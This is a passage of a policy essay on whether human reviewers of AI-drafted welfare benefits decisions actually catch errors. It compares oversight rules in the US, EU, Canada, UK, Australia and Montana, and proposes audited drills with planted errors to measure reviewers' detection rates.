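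The division matters to claimants because they can lose legal protection when a reviewer is only nominal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that are solely automated. Where the law allows exceptions, they can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. If the benefits office adds a reviewer who approves everything, it may be able to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, even though the claimant gains nothing from the review.

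In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to AI-drafted benefits decisions that reviewers almost always approve. If reviewers caught few of the errors planted in drafts to test them, that would be stronger evidence that they draw strongly on the drafts than a high approval rate alone.

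### Why a named official still matters

Agencies still have reasons to keep the official's name on the letter. A claimant who thinks a refusal is wrong needs to reach someone who can look at the file, explain the decision and change it. A tribunal may also need to question an official about what she considered. The official can do all of this after the decision even if she missed the original error.

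A person who is bad at catching errors may still be good at answering for them. At the approval stage, an official reviews thousands of drafts, nearly all of them correct. On appeal, the claimant has pointed to one decision, and usually to the part she thinks is wrong, so the error is much easier to find. Vigilance research therefore gives little reason to doubt appeals decided by people, as long as the official has time and doesn't start by reading the AI's reasons.

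But appeals help only people who file them, and someone who trusts the letter, can't read it or has already lost her home may never appeal. An agency therefore cannot use a good appeals process to excuse a low detection rate, and the number of appeals is a poor estimate of the number of errors.

The reply also doesn't require the agency to blame the named person. The letter could name an official with authority to reopen the claim, while the agency remains liable for the mistake. There is already some pressure to hold agencies responsible. Zerilli et al., in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a briefing for a British government department, warn that automation bias could have legal consequences for the department that relies on the system. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, a commentary for the Reason Foundation, wants enforceable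 accountability to cover both agencies' use of AI and their vendors'.

### What current rules ask of agencies

The rules below differ a good deal in who must review an AI's output, but none requires an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

| Rule | Human review | Training | Monitoring of the system | Measured detection by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight suited to high-impact uses | Yes | Yes | No |
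| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 72 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, by supplier and agency | No |
| Canada's directive | Final human decision at the two highest impact levels | Yes, depending on level | Yes | No |
| UK data protection law and guidance | On request, after significant solely automated decisions | In guidance | In guidance | No |
| Australia's technical standard, monitoring stage | Not mentioned in its overview | Not mentioned in its overview | Yes | No |
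| Montana's House Bill 178 | Yes, for decisions affecting people's rights | No | No | No |

In the United States, the White House budget office issued M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern AI in federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, deals with buying language models and leaves these requirements in place.

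M-25-21 comes fairly close to what Spatola wants, because its training requirement also calls for assessing operators. An agency could reasonably meet that requirement with planted errors. It could also use an end-of-course quiz, which would test whether reviewers know that the AI makes mistakes but not whether they notice them six months later. The memorandum also doesn't bind state and local offices, which handle much of the country's benefits casework. NIST's categories for monitoring after deployment don't fill the gap, because they describe practice and impose no duties.

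The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions for minor preparatory tasks. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the systems operate. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data that users provide.

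Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only awareness of it, and the experiments with warnings suggest that awareness does not reliably prevent the bias. The article's general standard of effective oversight is more promising. A supplier or agency that claims to meet that standard ought to have some evidence, and a detection rate would be the most direct kind. The Act leaves open whether regulators will ask for one. Article 72 has a similar gap, because a supplier can track the accuracy of its system's drafts for years without learning how reviewers handle the wrong ones.

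These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions. On that timetable, the three articles do not yet bind a benefits agency. The Act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems in use before the start date into line, unless their design changes significantly. An agency that installed its drafting tool this year might therefore not have to show before then that anyone can oversee it.

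*Canada.* The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments first complete an impact assessment, which places a system at one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive also covers staff training, explanations to the people affected, ways to challenge a decision, and monitoring of outcomes for unintended results.

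The directive relies on human decisions most heavily where errors do the most harm, which makes sense if review time is scarce. But it doesn't ask departments to check that the people making those decisions catch the system's mistakes. A department could monitor outcomes closely and see only that refusals had risen, without knowing whether its officials had begun to approve wrong drafts.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions, and the main changes took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". People affected by a significant decision of this kind can make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In its 2025 *AI Playbook*, the government also asks departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages.

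Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, addresses the reviewer's behaviour more directly. It advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output and why, and treats routine agreement without real assessment as a sign that a decision may be solely automated. The advice is sensible, but acceptance counts alone have the same weakness as the override rate.

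The Australian federal government's technical standard for AI devotes three of its statements to the monitoring stage. The overview of that stage, *Monitor*, calls for continuous performance evaluation, anomaly detection, intervention and incident response, and warns that changes in a system's inputs or operating environment can degrade the system. A reviewer who gradually stops checking is arguably such a change in the operating environment, but the overview does not mention reviewers, so an agency could follow it without ever examining their work.

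*Montana.* House Bill 178, from 2025, limits how state and local government may use AI. It requires a person in an appropriate position of responsibility to review AI recommendations and decisions that could affect people's rights, duties or privileges. This is the simplest of the six rules and the clearest example of what a bare review requirement leaves out. The benefits office would still comply two years after assigning a reviewer, even though she had stopped opening the payslip by then.

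A small amendment could fix much of this. Any rule that relies on human review as a safeguard could require the agency to estimate reviewers' detection and false alarm rates before launch and at set intervals afterwards, and to state how uncertain the estimates are. It would be better not to set one minimum detection rate for all agencies, because errors differ so much in severity and a single minimum would encourage agencies to test reviewers with planted errors that are easy to catch.

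### Who should run the tests

An office should not be the only one running tests of whether its officials catch planted mistakes, since American airports that tested their own staff tended to overstate detection. The system's supplier also has a conflict of interest, because it could lose the contract over poor results and could make its product look safer by planting mistakes that are easy to catch. The supplier still needs to know which kinds of error its system makes, and its engineers may have to build the software that holds back an altered decision.

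A central team within the agency is probably the best choice to run routine drills. It knows the rules, can lawfully handle claimants' files, and can pool results from enough offices to detect a trend. An outside auditor would check the team's work. This could be a national audit office, an inspectorate or a data protection regulator, depending on which of them already has the power to demand records.

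The risk of cheating is not the only reason to use an outsider. A central team answers to the same leaders who announced the time savings, and after a bad result those leaders may decide that the errors were unfair or the sample too small. Outsiders have also found failures that the organisations themselves had missed, as GAO did at the Transportation Security Administration and inspectors did at West Midlands Police.

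Outside auditors may not know the income rules well enough to write a subtle error, and sharing files with them creates a privacy risk. An auditor who lacks time may check only that a drill programme exists on paper, which would repeat the mistake of checking only that a reviewer exists. To avoid this, the auditor should plant some errors itself, with help from caseworkers at another agency. Showing that the central team had overstated detection by ten points would again take about 290 planted errors on each side, which is feasible for a national programme but not for one office.

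Different people need different parts of the results.

| Who | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The reviewer | Her own results, with an explanation of each missed error |
| Her manager | Results for the office as a whole |
| Agency headquarters | Results by office, including how many errors each received |
| The outside auditor | All results, the altered drafts and the agency's response |
| The supplier | The types of mistake its system makes, but nothing about individual staff |
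| The public | Yearly detection and false alarm rates for each use of AI |

A central government body could also collect results from many agencies and warn the others when one finds a problem with, say, back payments. This would fit Stein and colleagues' proposal for connected government data, which draws on how other industries share information.

If an agency publishes the results of testing its reviewers, a claimant could cite a detection rate of 50 percent in her appeal, and a newspaper could print it. An agency that never tested its reviewers would have no such figure to defend, even if its reviewers were worse. Cautious managers therefore have a reason to avoid testing while it is voluntary. A legal duty to test would remove much of the advantage of not testing, because an agency without results would have to explain why it had none.
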